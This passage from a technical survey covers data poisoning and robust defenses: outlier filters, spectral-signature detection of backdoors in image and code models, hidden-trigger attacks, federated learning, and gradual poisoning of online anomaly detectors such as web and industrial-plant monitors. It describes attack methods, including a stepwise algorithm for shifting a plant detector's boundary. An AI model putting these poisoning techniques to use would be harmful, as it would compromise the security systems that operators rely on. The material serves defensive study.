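Its central idea is that planted records can't move the mean far without also raising the variance in the direction of the shift. Take any direction $v$ and project all the records onto it. If $g$ is the gap between the average planted record and the average benign one along $v$, the planted records move the mean by $\varepsilon g$. The variance along $v$ is

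$$\operatorname{Var}_v = (1-\varepsilon)\operatorname{Var}_v(\text{benign}) + \varepsilon\operatorname{Var}_v(\text{planted}) + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,g^2 .$$

Moving the mean by δ requires a gap of δ/ε, so the last term is $(1-\varepsilon)\,\delta^2/\varepsilon$. The figures below are for ε = 0.05 and benign data with variance 1 in every direction.

| Shift of the mean | Gap between planted and benign records | Variance added |
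|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 475 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 4.75 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.19 |

A shift of 5 is obvious, while a shift of 0.1 is hard to detect but does little harm. Planted records scattered in random directions are also hard to detect, but their effects on the mean largely cancel out. A defender therefore needs to find planted records only when a group of them shifts the mean in one direction.

The defender can find the direction of largest variance without trying every direction, because it is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix, which standard software computes quickly. The Abilene detector used the same calculation to find normal traffic, and here the defender uses it to find signs of tampering.

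### The filtering algorithm

The filter of Diakonikolas and colleagues repeats a few steps:

1. Compute the mean and covariance matrix of the remaining records.
2. Find the direction with the largest variance.
3. If that variance is no larger than clean data could plausibly produce, stop and return the mean.
4. Otherwise, project the records onto that direction and look for a distance beyond which there are far more records than clean data would allow.
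5. Remove the records beyond that distance and go back to step 1.

Suppose 950 of 1,000 records are benign and 50 are planted, and the planted ones lie 10 benign standard deviations from the true mean along some direction. In those units, the planted records raise the mean along that direction from 0 to 0.5 and the variance from 1 to 5.7. In clean data, only a few records in a million would lie more than 5 units from the shifted mean, but here 5% do. The filter removes them, and the mean returns to about 0. If there were 10,000 features and the planted records looked ordinary in every other direction, their total distance from the true mean would be about 100.5, well within the range of benign records, so only projecting the data onto that direction would reveal them.

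A removal step may also discard benign records. The proof requires the algorithm to remove more planted records than benign ones, so that the total loss of benign data stays in proportion to ε. This is harder to ensure with heavy-tailed data, because some benign records are extreme too, so the algorithm then draws the cutoff at random, favouring high values. One way is to draw it so that a record's chance of removal is proportional to the square of its distance along the suspicious direction. When the variance is far too large, planted records account for most of the squared distance and therefore for most of the expected removals.

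Some versions reduce the weight of suspicious records instead of deleting them. Diakonikolas and Kane describe one that searches for weights under which no direction has excess variance and no record counts for more than $1/(1-\varepsilon)$ times its normal share. It needs fewer assumptions than some filters, but its optimisation method is slow. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) states that the fastest current algorithms need only a logarithmic number of passes over the data.

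### What the guarantee says and what it assumes

The proof depends on a property of the clean data called stability. A set of records is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-stable if removing any share ε of it, however chosen, moves the mean by at most δ in every direction and leaves the variance in every direction within $\delta^2/\varepsilon$ of 1. Removing the highest 5% of a normal distribution, for instance, moves its mean by 0.11 standard deviations. If the clean data are stable and the contaminated data have a variance of at most $1+\lambda$ in every direction, then their mean is within the order of

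$$\delta + \sqrt{\varepsilon\lambda}$$

of the truth. For ε = 0.05 and a remaining excess λ of 0.2, the second term is 0.1. The filter can stop once λ is small because the mean is then provably close, even if some planted records remain.

The size of δ depends on the tails of the clean data. The table gives the main results, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. "Light tails" means that, in every direction, extreme values are at most about as common as in a normal distribution.

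| Estimate | Assumption about clean data | Error scale | At ε = 0.05 | Records needed for 10,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Light tails, known covariance | $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ | 0.09 | $d/\varepsilon^2$ = 4 million |
| Mean | Variance at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction | $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$ | 0.22σ | $d/\varepsilon$ = 200,000 |
| Covariance | Normal distribution | $\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | 0.15 | $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ = 40 billion |

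The sample sizes are large because chance alone can make the data vary more in some directions than in others. With 10,000 features and 4 million clean records, the direction that varies most has a sample variance of about 1.1, although the true variance is 1 in every direction. With 20,000 records it would be about 2.9, and the filter couldn't distinguish a modest planted excess from chance. A server with a million events a day collects 4 million records in four days, but would need about 110 years to collect 40 billion.

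This makes the assumption of a known covariance awkward. A defender who knows the covariance can rescale the data so that every direction has variance 1, but usually the defender has to estimate it from the same contaminated records. If the covariance is unknown, only the weaker guarantee in the second row applies, where σ is the spread in the most variable direction. On a backbone network, a few directions contain nearly all the variation, and the detector looks for attacks in the others. If the most variable direction varies 100 times as much as one of these others, the bound allows an error of 22 standard deviations in the less variable direction. The actual error may be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

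The weaker error bound comes from the defender's limited knowledge, not from a flaw in the algorithm. If the defender knows only that the variance is at most $\sigma^2$, a benign minority could make up 5% of the records and lie $4.5\sigma$ from the rest. An attacker's cluster of that size and distance would look the same, and mistaking one for the other changes the estimated mean by $0.22\sigma$.

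The theorems of Diakonikolas and colleagues hold with 90% probability, which is low for a detector that retrains every day. *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* (2020) shows that the same filter comes close to the best possible error at much higher confidence. A defender also rarely knows ε. *All-In-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean* (2020) presents an efficient estimator for Gaussian data that doesn't need to know ε and tolerates contamination up to about 28%. The simplest chaff attack on Abilene altered about half of the time slots, well above that limit.

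All these results concern the distribution that produced the clean training data, but traffic changes after training. For some prediction models with a linear core, Li and colleagues allow for both contaminated training data and a limited shift in the distribution between training and use. They estimate the worst-case loss under such a shift with an error of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$.

### How the filter performed in experiments

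Diakonikolas and colleagues tested the filter on simulated normal data with 100 to 400 features and 10% contamination, using 100,000 to 400,000 records. Its error was almost the same as the error from averaging only the clean records. The errors of the ordinary mean, simple pruning and the spatial median all grew with the number of features. The researchers got similar results with several kinds of planted data, but they didn't report an attack optimised against the filter.

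Getting this performance took some tuning. A direct implementation of the 2016 algorithm often removed no outliers because its constants were too conservative. The authors therefore adjusted the cutoff until the filter removed between 0.5 and 1.5 times the assumed share of bad records. The proofs don't cover this tuning, which again requires knowing ε roughly.

They also tested the covariance version, which applies the same idea to pairs of features. It searches for a quadratic combination of features that varies more than it would under a normal distribution, and removes the records with extreme values of that combination. With 10,000 features there are about 50 million pairs. They ran short of memory well before that, and their covariance tests stopped at 100 features.

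One test of the filter used genetic data from 1,387 Europeans. A principal component analysis of the clean data arranges these people roughly as on a map of Europe. Planted records destroyed the map, and the filter largely restored it. But it also removed real people, particularly from Turkey and eastern Europe. Only four people in the data were from Turkey, so they were outliers in the statistical sense. An intrusion detector could similarly remove rare but legitimate activity, such as the backups in the earlier MCD example.

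### Looking for backdoors in neural networks

Defenders can use the same calculation to search for poisoned examples in a neural network's training data. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a small mark, or trigger, to some training images and gives them a false label. The trained network classifies ordinary images correctly but gives that false label to any image with the trigger, so an accuracy test on clean data doesn't reveal the attack.

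Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed the first defence of this kind. They train the network on the suspect data and record, for each image, the activations in one of its late layers. These numbers are the network's learned representation of the image. For each class they then subtract the average representation, find the direction of largest variance $v$, and give image $i$ the score

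$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2 ,$$

where $R(x_i)$ is its representation and $\bar R$ is the average. They remove the images with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the assumed number of poisoned ones, and train a new network from scratch on the rest. Unlike the filter, this is a single pass, and it always removes the same number of images.

Tests of the defence used CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. Poisoned images were added, amounting to 5% or 10% of one class. In a typical case with 5%, the network put 99.8% of images with the trigger in the attacker's class. After the defence removed suspect images and the network was retrained, this fell to 1.0%, compared with 0.8% for a network trained only on clean data. In one case the defence missed 57 of 250 poisoned images, but the attack's success rate still fell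 from 74% to 2%. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 92% and 93%.

The method failed on raw pixels, where natural differences between images swamp the trigger. It worked on learned representations because the trigger predicts the label so well that training amplifies it. Tran and colleagues also proved a condition for success. If clean and poisoned representations have means $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ and variances of at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the top direction separates them when

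$$\lVert\mu_D-\mu_W\rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

For ε = 0.05, the two means must lie about 11σ apart, a strong requirement that an attacker does not have to meet.

When estimating a mean, planted records that escape the filter do little harm, because those that would move the mean far stand out. But a neural network can learn a backdoor from a few poisoned examples whether or not they shift the average representation, so the attack may succeed if the filter misses some of them.

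### The hidden-trigger attack

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020) describes an attack that puts no false labels or visible triggers in the training data. To make a network mistake a source class for a target class, the attacker takes target images, keeps their correct labels, and changes each pixel by at most 16 out of 255 levels, too little for a person to notice. The changes make each image's internal features in the network resemble those of a source image with the trigger pasted on. The trigger itself appears only when the attacker uses the backdoor.

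The victim takes a network that someone else trained, freezes every layer except the last, and trains the last layer to tell the two classes apart. With 100 poisoned images among 900 in the target class, accuracy on source images with the trigger fell from 99% to 44%, while accuracy on clean images stayed at 98%.

Saha and colleagues then applied spectral signatures only to the class they knew was poisoned, which made the task easier. The defence removed the 135 images with the highest scores, 15% of the class. In eight of ten pairs of classes, all 135 were clean and all 100 poisoned images remained. In the other two pairs, it removed 55 and 8 poisoned images. Removing 135 images at random would have caught 15 on average, so the defence did worse than chance in nine of the ten pairs. Apparently the poisoned images lay closer to the middle than most clean ones along the direction the method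 examined.

The assumption that the two groups are separated failed. Poisoned and clean target images were close together in the network's features, so the direction of largest variance reflected natural differences between clean images. The way the victim trained the network may have contributed, because with the earlier layers frozen, training couldn't amplify the backdoor in the features as it had in the experiments of Tran and colleagues.

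### Correcting for natural variation

A robust estimate of the covariance can help when natural variation hides the poisoned examples. Suppose clean representations have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and 5% of the examples are poisoned and shifted by 10 in the second direction. The variance is 100 in the first direction and about 5.75 in the second, so the original method examines the wrong one. If the defender first divides the values in each direction by their clean standard deviation, the variances become 1 and 5.75, and the poisoned examples stand out.

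Rescaling works only if the covariance estimate is robust. The ordinary covariance matrix includes the poisoned examples, so rescaling by it gives every direction a variance of 1 and erases the signal. But robust covariance estimation needs a lot of data. The layer that Saha and colleagues matched has 4,096 values per image, and 900 images are too few to estimate a covariance matrix of that size even without an attacker. A defender would first have to reduce the representation to a few directions, and might discard the one that separates poisoned examples from clean ones. If the two overlap in every direction, rescaling doesn't help.

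### Code models

Networks that process source code are an obvious target, since much of their training data comes from public repositories. *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi, 2020) was the first paper to apply spectral signatures to them. Its triggers were pieces of code that never run, so the poisoned programs still worked normally. The single top direction didn't separate these programs from clean ones, so Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi had to compute scores from several directions. The choice of representation also mattered, since the output of the encoder, the part that turns a program into numbers, worked for one network design but not for another.

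Later researchers mostly kept a fixed setting of ten directions. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) compared this setting with alternatives on models that write short descriptions of Python functions. The poisoned models described functions containing the trigger as loading safely from disk. The experiments covered three kinds of trigger and three poisoning rates. Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time, even with 1% of the data poisoned.

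The authors judged the usual setting suboptimal in six of the nine scenarios. Some of the remaining attack success rates were:

| Trigger | Share of data poisoned | Usual setting | Best setting found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same inserted code every time | 5% | 98.25% | 28.07% |
| Inserted code that varies at random | 5% | 100% | 4.29% |
| Inserted code that varies at random | 10% | 100% | 99.02% |
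| Variables renamed to suit each program | 10% | 38.95% | 13.68% |

No setting worked well at every poisoning rate. At a rate of 1%, the average attack success rate was 11% for settings with ten or more directions and 98% for settings with three or fewer. At 5% and 10%, settings with fewer directions did slightly better on average, though attacks still succeeded most of the time. A defender who doesn't know the poisoning rate can't tell which setting to use, and the best settings in the table were identified by measuring attack success afterwards. Le and colleagues suggest estimating the rate from unexpectedly good test scores, which appear when the test data are poisoned too.

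They also found that the share of the remaining data that was clean predicted whether the attack still worked much better than the share of poisoned examples removed, with a rank correlation of 0.76 instead of 0.31. A smaller test used Qwen2.5-Coder, a more recent language model, with 1% of the data poisoned. Using 50 directions instead of ten halved the success rates of two attacks, to 12.5% and 50%, but the simplest attack, which inserts identical code every time, still succeeded 100% of the time.

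### Federated learning

In federated learning, many participants, called clients, train a shared model on their own data and send only the model's parameters to a central server. The server can't inspect the training data, so it can't compute spectral scores. *SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) has the clients compute them instead. Each client flags suspicious examples with these scores and with a second method that splits each class into two clusters and flags the smaller one. The client then trains a small generator to imitate the flagged examples and sends the generator's parameters to the server, which averages them across clients after every training round. After training, the server uses the averaged generator to produce artificial suspicious images and trains the shared model to favor no class on those images.

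In simulations with 100 clients, of which 20% to 40% were malicious, this defense reduced average attack success on CIFAR-10 from 98.4% to 4.0%. Accuracy on clean images fell from 81.7% to 77.9%. On a set of traffic-sign images, attack success fell from 99.1% to 3.9% and accuracy from 96.2% to 91.2%. Most of the security gain on CIFAR-10 came from clustering, which reduced average attack success to 5.8% without the spectral scores, but accuracy then dropped to 70.7%. The server also used 500 clean images from the test set, which may have inflated the accuracy figures somewhat.

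The larger problem is that Wehbi and colleagues assume malicious clients poison their data but then run the detection step and train the generator honestly. An attacker who controls a client's device could leave the poisoned examples out of detection, or send the server a generator trained on harmless images.

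## Detectors that keep learning from live data

The guarantees described so far apply to a fixed set of training data. Many detectors keep updating their model while they run, so an attacker can keep tampering with what they learn.

### Why detectors retrain

Normal behaviour changes as users adopt new software, companies add servers and traffic varies with the season. Researchers call this concept drift. A detector trained only once treats the new behaviour as anomalous, and *METANOIA* (2025) warns that the resulting false alarms can reach an unacceptable level. According to the paper, neither collecting unlimited training data nor strictly constraining what users do is a feasible remedy. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) cites an industrial testbed where a detector trained on older data had become useless on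 newer data from the same equipment.

*Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (2026) lists common ways to adapt a system to new data: retraining from scratch on each batch, adjusting the existing model gradually, or, if nobody has labelled the new data, training on labels the system assigned itself. An anomaly detector that learns from everything it didn't flag is much like the last kind, because its own output determines what it learns next. The attacker in the server example exploited this by submitting points just inside the boundary, each of which moved the boundary slightly further.

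### How far planted points can move the centre

Kloft and Laskov worked out how far such an attack can get against the simple detector from the first section, which raises an alarm when a point lies more than a distance $r$ from the running mean $c$. The detector starts from clean data and updates $c$ using only the points it accepts. It keeps the radius $r$ fixed because an attacker could poison a learned radius too.

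They measure the attacker's progress by the displacement $D$, the distance the centre has moved towards the attack, counted in radii:

$$D_i = \frac{(c_i - c_0)\cdot a}{r},$$

where $c_0$ is the original centre, $c_i$ the centre after $i$ points, and $a$ a vector of length 1 pointing from $c_0$ to the attack. An attack that starts half a radius outside the boundary passes once $D$ reaches 0.5. In the earlier server example, the radius was 300 characters and the exploit lay 100 characters outside the boundary, so the attacker needed a $D$ of 1/3.

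The most effective planted point lies on the boundary in the direction of the attack, at $c_i + ra$. The detector rejects anything further out, and any other accepted point moves the centre less in that direction. How far each planted point moves the centre depends on how the detector weights new data.

**Unlimited memory.** Suppose the detector averages everything it has ever accepted, starting with $n$ clean points. The $k$-th planted point has a weight of $1/(n+k)$ and lies one radius from the current centre, so it increases $D$ by $1/(n+k)$. Adding up these steps gives

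$$D_i = \sum_{k=1}^{i}\frac{1}{n+k} \;\le\; \ln\!\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right).$$

The attacker therefore needs at least $n(e^{D}-1)$ points. With $n$ = 1,000, a displacement of $D$ = 3 takes about 19,000 points. But a detector that keeps all its past data also adapts more and more slowly to legitimate change, which defeats the purpose of retraining.

**A fixed window.** To keep adapting, the detector can give every new point the same weight:

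$$c_{i+1} = c_i + \frac{1}{n}(x_i - c_i).$$

Now every planted point increases $D$ by $1/n$, so $D_i = i/n$ and a displacement of 3 takes only 3,000 points. The detector can also keep the last $n$ points themselves and discard one whenever it accepts another. Discarding a random point gives the same result on average. Discarding the oldest point is worse, because the attacker's first 1,000 points replace only benign ones and move the centre by 1.7 radii. Kloft and Laskov also simulated discarding the point nearest to the new one, which should preserve the variety of the data. $D$ still grew linearly, and with many features it grew faster than $i/n$.

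**A limited share of traffic.** Both calculations assume that the attacker sends everything the detector learns from. Suppose instead that each arriving point is planted with probability ν and benign otherwise, and that the benign points still average $c_0$. The share ν plays the role of the contamination fraction ε, but for a stream of data. A planted point increases $D$ by $1/n$, while a benign one reduces it by $D/n$ on average, so the expected displacement follows

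$$E(D_{i+1}) = E(D_i) + \frac{\nu-(1-\nu)\,E(D_i)}{n}.$$

The further the centre has moved, the harder the benign traffic pulls it back. The two forces balance when $\nu = (1-\nu)D$, so the expected displacement never exceeds

$$\frac{\nu}{1-\nu},$$

however long the attack lasts. This limit is simply the number of planted points per benign point. With 5% of the traffic, the attacker can expect to move the centre by at most 0.053 radii. In the server example, the attacker would need 25%.

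The table compares the attacker's effort for $n$ = 1,000. The middle columns assume that the attacker controls all the traffic.

| Displacement needed | Planted points, unlimited memory | Planted points, fixed window | Smallest share of traffic, fixed window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 62 | 60 | 5.7% |
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 | 15.3% |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 | 75% |

Unlimited memory helps a lot against distant attacks but hardly at all against attacks close to the boundary. The real web attacks described below needed displacements between 0.06 and 0.18.

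The limit applies to the expected displacement, so the centre can still move beyond it by chance. With ν = 5% and a window of 100 points, the random arrival of planted points makes $D$ fluctuate around 0.053 with a standard deviation of about 0.017. An attacker who needs a displacement of 0.08 will eventually reach it by waiting. The standard deviation shrinks as the window grows, falling to about 0.005 at 1,000 points. A longer window therefore makes the guarantee more reliable, but it also slows the detector's adaptation to real change.

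### Stopping updates when false alarms rise

The calculation for a limited share also assumes that the detector accepts every benign point. But as the ball moves towards the attack, benign points on the far side fall outside it. The detector rejects them and stops learning from them, so they no longer pull the centre back and the attack speeds up.

These rejections are false alarms, which gives the defender a warning sign. Kloft and Laskov propose a rule: if the false-alarm rate exceeds a limit α, stop learning and return to a safe earlier state. As long as the rule hasn't triggered, the detector rejects at most a share α of benign points. This helps the attacker in two ways. The benign pull weakens by at most the factor $1-\alpha$, and the benign points that remain lean towards the attack by at most α radii on average. Putting both into the balance gives

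$$E(D) \le \frac{\nu+\alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)} .$$

When α = 0, this equals the previous limit. With ν = 5%, an α of 0.5% raises the limit only from 0.053 to 0.058, while an α of 10% raises it to 0.170. The rule therefore works best if the detector already has few false alarms.

The proof requires benign data to be symmetric around the original centre along the attack direction. Otherwise, returning to the earlier state could itself favour the attacker. Kloft and Laskov acknowledge that this symmetry can fail for some of the richer models they extend the method to.

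### Tests on web traffic

To test the theory, Kloft and Laskov recorded ten days of web requests at a Fraunhofer research institute in Germany. They drew 2,950 of the 145,069 requests at random as benign data. They used 69 instances of 20 real exploits as attacks, taken from Metasploit, a toolkit that security testers use to break into systems. The detector counted how often each sequence of three bytes occurred in a request and scaled the counts so that long requests didn't dominate.

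Poisoning was easy when the attacker fully controlled the training data. Starting from 250 benign requests, the attacker got all 20 exploits accepted after replacing between 2% and 35% of that number. The attack was still harder in practice than in the geometric analysis, because the attacker has to turn an ideal point into a request that a server will process. Kloft and Laskov approximated the ideal points by joining pieces of ordinary requests. An attacker could hide this text in the body of a request type that doesn't need a body, since the server ignores it there. These approximations roughly halved the speed of the attack compared with $D = i/n$ and made the requests longer, and so more conspicuous.

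For an attacker with limited control, they trained the detector on 1,000 requests, set the radius so that 0.1% of benign requests raised an alarm, and measured how far each exploit lay outside the boundary. The distances ranged from 0.058 to 0.179 radii. Solving $D = \nu/(1-\nu)$ for ν gives the critical share of traffic,

$$\nu_{\text{crit}} = \frac{D}{1+D},$$

which ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%.

Kloft and Laskov then simulated poisoning for the exploits at the two ends of this range. For the furthest, an attack on Microsoft's web server software, the predicted critical share was 15.2%, and poisoning failed when the attacker supplied 14% of the traffic but succeeded at 16%. For the nearest, the predicted share was 5.5%, and poisoning failed at 4.5% but succeeded at 6%. They set a 0.5% limit on false alarms to avoid disrupting normal operation.

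Security theorems and experiments rarely agree this closely. But the simulations covered two exploits on one site, and they drew benign requests at random from a fixed pool, so the benign mean was stable by construction. The experiment therefore tested the mathematics under its own assumptions without testing whether live traffic satisfies them.

### How well the assumptions hold

**A known cap on the attacker's share.** Kloft and Laskov argue that sending 5% to 20% of the traffic could be prohibitively expensive on a highly visible site, but it may be cheap elsewhere. A server with a million benign requests a day receives about 12 a second, so an attacker could reach 15.2% of the total by sending about two a second.

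The cap also has to hold at every hour. If benign traffic falls to two requests a second at night, an attacker who sends one a second controls a third of the traffic and can expect to move the centre by up to 0.5 radii. A window of 1,000 requests then covers less than six minutes, so the attacker has plenty of time to do this before morning. A defender can limit how many requests each user contributes to training, but this works only if the attacker can't easily pose as many users. A window that covers several days also helps, because it averages quiet hours with busy ones.

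The theorem assumes that the average of benign traffic stays the same, but detectors retrain because that average changes. Suppose ν is 10%, which limits the expected displacement to 0.111 radii, and an exploit lies 0.153 radii outside the boundary. If benign traffic shifts by 0.05 radii in that direction, the total displacement can reach 0.161 radii, which is enough for the exploit to pass. Legitimate drift also causes false alarms, so it can trigger the rule that stops learning just when retraining is most needed.

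A defender can reduce the attacker's influence by pulling the centre back towards a trusted reference point at every update, but the detector then follows legitimate changes less closely. If this pull is half as strong as the pull of new data, an attacker with 20% of the traffic can expect to move the centre by 0.154 radii instead of 0.25. However, if the benign average changes, the centre moves only two thirds of the way to the new average.

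Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, offer a way to choose such settings. They treat poisoning as a sequence of decisions by an attacker who watches the model and adapts every planted point to it. For a running mean and for simple linear classifiers, they compute an upper bound on the long-run average damage from any such strategy. The defender then chooses the strength of the pull, or of random noise added to the updates, by weighing this bound against accuracy on clean data. The bound covers more strategies than the analysis by Kloft and Laskov, who consider only attackers who make the largest possible gain at each step. But it limits only average damage, and an intruder may need the detector to fail only once. It also assumes that each point is poisoned with a fixed probability.

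To apply the stopping rule, the defender has to know which alarms are false. Kloft and Laskov measured the false-alarm rate on 500 requests known to be benign, so a limit of 0.5% meant two or three alarms. For live use, they suggest holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the rate before the detector learns from it. A team that can tolerate a rate of only 0.005%, or one false alarm in 20,000 benign requests, may need hundreds of thousands of requests to notice a modest rise.

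Holding data back doesn't show which requests are benign. A vetted reference set does, but it goes out of date as traffic changes. Analysts can judge recent alarms instead, but they make mistakes, and an attacker can influence the result by flooding the detector with odd but harmless requests. Analysts will mark the resulting alarms as false, which could stop the updates and leave the model to go out of date.

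### Gradual attacks on other systems

The same tactic works against very different systems. In *The Frog-Boiling Attack*, Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues (2012) studied network coordinate systems, such as the one used by Azureus, a popular file-sharing program. These systems give every computer a position on a virtual map so that others can estimate the delay between two machines that have never been in contact. Two research teams had independently shown that false reports could disrupt these maps, and had proposed filtering the reports with outlier detection. Chan-Tin and colleagues defeated the filters and caused more disruption than earlier attacks. They concluded that outlier detection alone cannot secure such a system. An attacker could likewise increase the chaff on Abilene gradually over many weeks.

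Bhargava's *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* derives estimates of the expected minimum number of planted points needed to defeat three common detectors. Unlike the centroid detector, these can follow irregularly shaped clusters of normal data. Bhargava also built a defence that looks for the drift that poisoning causes. It could detect attacks but made the anomaly detector less accurate.

### Neural detectors in industrial plants

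Kravchik and colleagues attacked neural networks that monitor industrial plants. These detectors are autoencoders, which compress a short sequence of sensor readings and then reconstruct it. A large reconstruction error means the readings don't fit the learned pattern. The detectors retrain on recent readings that raised no alarm.

In their scenario, the attacker controls one sensor and knows the detector in full. The aim is to send a false reading later, such as a low water level in a full tank, so that the controller lets the tank overflow. The simpler of their two methods works as follows:

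1. Take the last false signal that the detector accepted, and try one halfway between it and the planned attack.
2. If this would raise an alarm, try a smaller step.
3. Otherwise, feed in the signal and let the detector retrain on it.
4. Repeat until the planned attack raises no alarm.

They tested this method on seven attacks on data from a water-treatment testbed in Singapore, three of them at a stricter alarm threshold. When the detector examined two readings at a time, the attacker needed between 1 and 11 poisoned samples, each a longer stretch of false readings. With 30 readings at a time, the attacker needed between 5 and 39, and one attack failed.

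In a real plant, controllers respond to a false reading by opening and closing valves, which changes other sensors' readings and may expose the attack or shut the plant down too early. Recorded data can't capture this response, so Kravchik and colleagues also used a simulated chemical plant, and trained two more models to predict how the plant would respond and when it would shut down. The attacker's goal was to force a shutdown without warning. Before poisoning, the four attacks each produced between 73 and 349 alerts. After 4 to 11 poisoned samples, three produced none. The fourth still produced 71, but only immediately before the shutdown, too late to help.

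The cap on the attacker's share of the readings offers little protection against an attacker who controls a sensor, and so controls all of its readings and leaves no benign ones to correct the model. Only the other sensors, whose readings should agree with that sensor's, limit the attacker.

The poisoning depended heavily on knowledge of the detector. Poison designed for the autoencoder failed in all 70 tests against a network with a different design, although it reduced that network's error on the planned attack. As a defence, lowering the alarm threshold forced the attacker to use more samples and stopped some attacks, but setting it too low would cause false alarms. Using longer sequences had a similar effect but slightly reduced accuracy. The F1 score, which combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are real, fell from 0.846 for single readings to 0.824 for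 sequences of 40. Running two detectors with different sequence lengths raised the number of samples needed for one artificial attack from 5 or 8 to 62, but nobody has proved a limit on what a better attack could do.

These results apply to plants whose detectors learn online. According to *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026), many operators instead build or refresh their models offline from curated logs. This lets people inspect the data first.

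### Drift detectors as a defence and a target

Some systems use a separate drift detector to decide when to retrain and on what. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, studied a system that selects the files least like its training data, usually 500 of them. Analysts inspect these files, and the system adds them to the training set of its malware classifier. A poisoned file therefore has to look unusual enough to be selected, whereas the centroid detector learns only from points that look normal.

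In their scenario, to create a backdoor, the attacker adds a trigger to harmless files and uploads them to a platform that supplies the training data. Analysts correctly label these files as harmless. The attacker then adds the same trigger to malware, which must both fool the classifier and avoid being selected for inspection. The researchers found that some attacks that worked against the classifier did not work well against the drift detector, so the combination can be harder to beat than the classifier alone.

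But drift alarms are a poor sign of poisoning. *Online AutoML* (2026) poisoned models that learn continuously from the traffic of internet-connected devices, and checked whether a standard drift detector's alarms coincided with poisoned samples. None did when the attacker gave samples false labels, and only a few did when the attacker added noise to the data. In one case with a poisoning rate of 40%, one of 24 alarms fell on a poisoned sample.

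## Setting the alarm threshold and paying for robustness in false alarms

A detector with robust estimates of centre and spread still needs a threshold, and robustness can cause more false alarms even when nobody attacks. Robust estimates are less precise on clean data, robust methods can misclassify unusual benign records as corrupt, and the formula that turns a robust estimate into a threshold may be based on the wrong distribution.

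### What robustness costs on clean data

Because the median and the MAD have efficiencies of only 64% and 37% on normal data, a threshold built from them varies more from one training set to the next. The median plus three scaled MADs needs about 2.5 times as many records to be as precise as the mean plus three standard deviations. With 100 records, the standard error of this robust threshold is 0.37 standard deviations. If the threshold is too low by that much, the detector flags 0.43% of benign readings on the high side instead of 0.135%. With 10,000 records, a threshold one standard error too low raises the rate only to 0.15%.

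More data doesn't reduce false alarms from benign minorities, such as the nightly backups in the MCD example. Suppose the backups make up 15% of a server's records and lie eight standard deviations above the rest. The mean plus three standard deviations is then 10.3, and only about 1% of backups exceed it. The median plus three scaled MADs is 4.0, and practically every backup exceeds it, so the false-alarm rate is about 15%.

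The third source of extra false alarms is the assumption that benign readings are normally distributed. If they are, a threshold of three scaled MADs on each side of the median flags 0.27% of them. The Laplace distribution, with density proportional to $e^{-|x|/b}$, has heavier tails. Its MAD is $b\ln 2$, so three scaled MADs equal $3\times1.4826\times0.693\,b = 3.08\,b$, and the share of readings beyond that distance is $e^{-3.08}$, or 4.6%. With a million benign readings a day, daily false alarms rise from 2,700 to about 46,000.

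| Threshold on each side | Normal readings flagged | Laplace readings flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 0.27% | 1.4% |
| 3 scaled MADs | 0.27% | 4.6% |
| 4.06 scaled MADs | 0.005% | 1.5% |
| 9.64 scaled MADs | practically none | 0.005% |

The standard deviation does better than the MAD on Laplace data because benign extreme values inflate it. A team with a false-alarm budget of 0.005% that wrongly assumes its data are normal gets about 300 times as many false alarms as the budget allows. If it assumes a Laplace distribution, as ANTIDOTE does for its residuals, but the data are normal, attacks can go more than twice as far before raising an alarm as they could under the correct assumption.

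### Calibrating on held-out data

A defender can measure false alarms directly instead of guessing the distribution. The defender trains the detector on some of the benign records and computes anomaly scores for the rest, the calibration set. The defender then sets the threshold so that only a share φ of the calibration records score at or above it.

Conformal prediction, a family of methods that attach guarantees to the output of any model, makes this exact. If the calibration scores are $s_1,\dots,s_n$, a new event with score $s$ gets the conformal p-value

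$$\hat p(s) = \frac{1+\#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1},$$

and the detector raises an alarm when $\hat p \le \varphi$. With 999 calibration records and a budget of 1%, it raises an alarm when at most nine of them score as high as the new event.

Araz and Spannowsky (2026), in *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches*, give a short proof that this respects the budget. If the new event is benign and comes from the same source as the calibration records, its score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the joint ranking. Its chance of landing in the top ten of 1,000 is therefore 1%. So for benign events

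$$P(\hat p \le \varphi) \le \varphi ,$$

whatever the detector, the distribution of scores or the number of calibration records. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, also give a lower limit. If scores never tie, the false-alarm rate is at least $\varphi - 1/(n+1)$, so with enough records the detector uses nearly its whole budget.

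The guarantee covers only false alarms. A detector that assigns scores at random also satisfies it, but catches just 1% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

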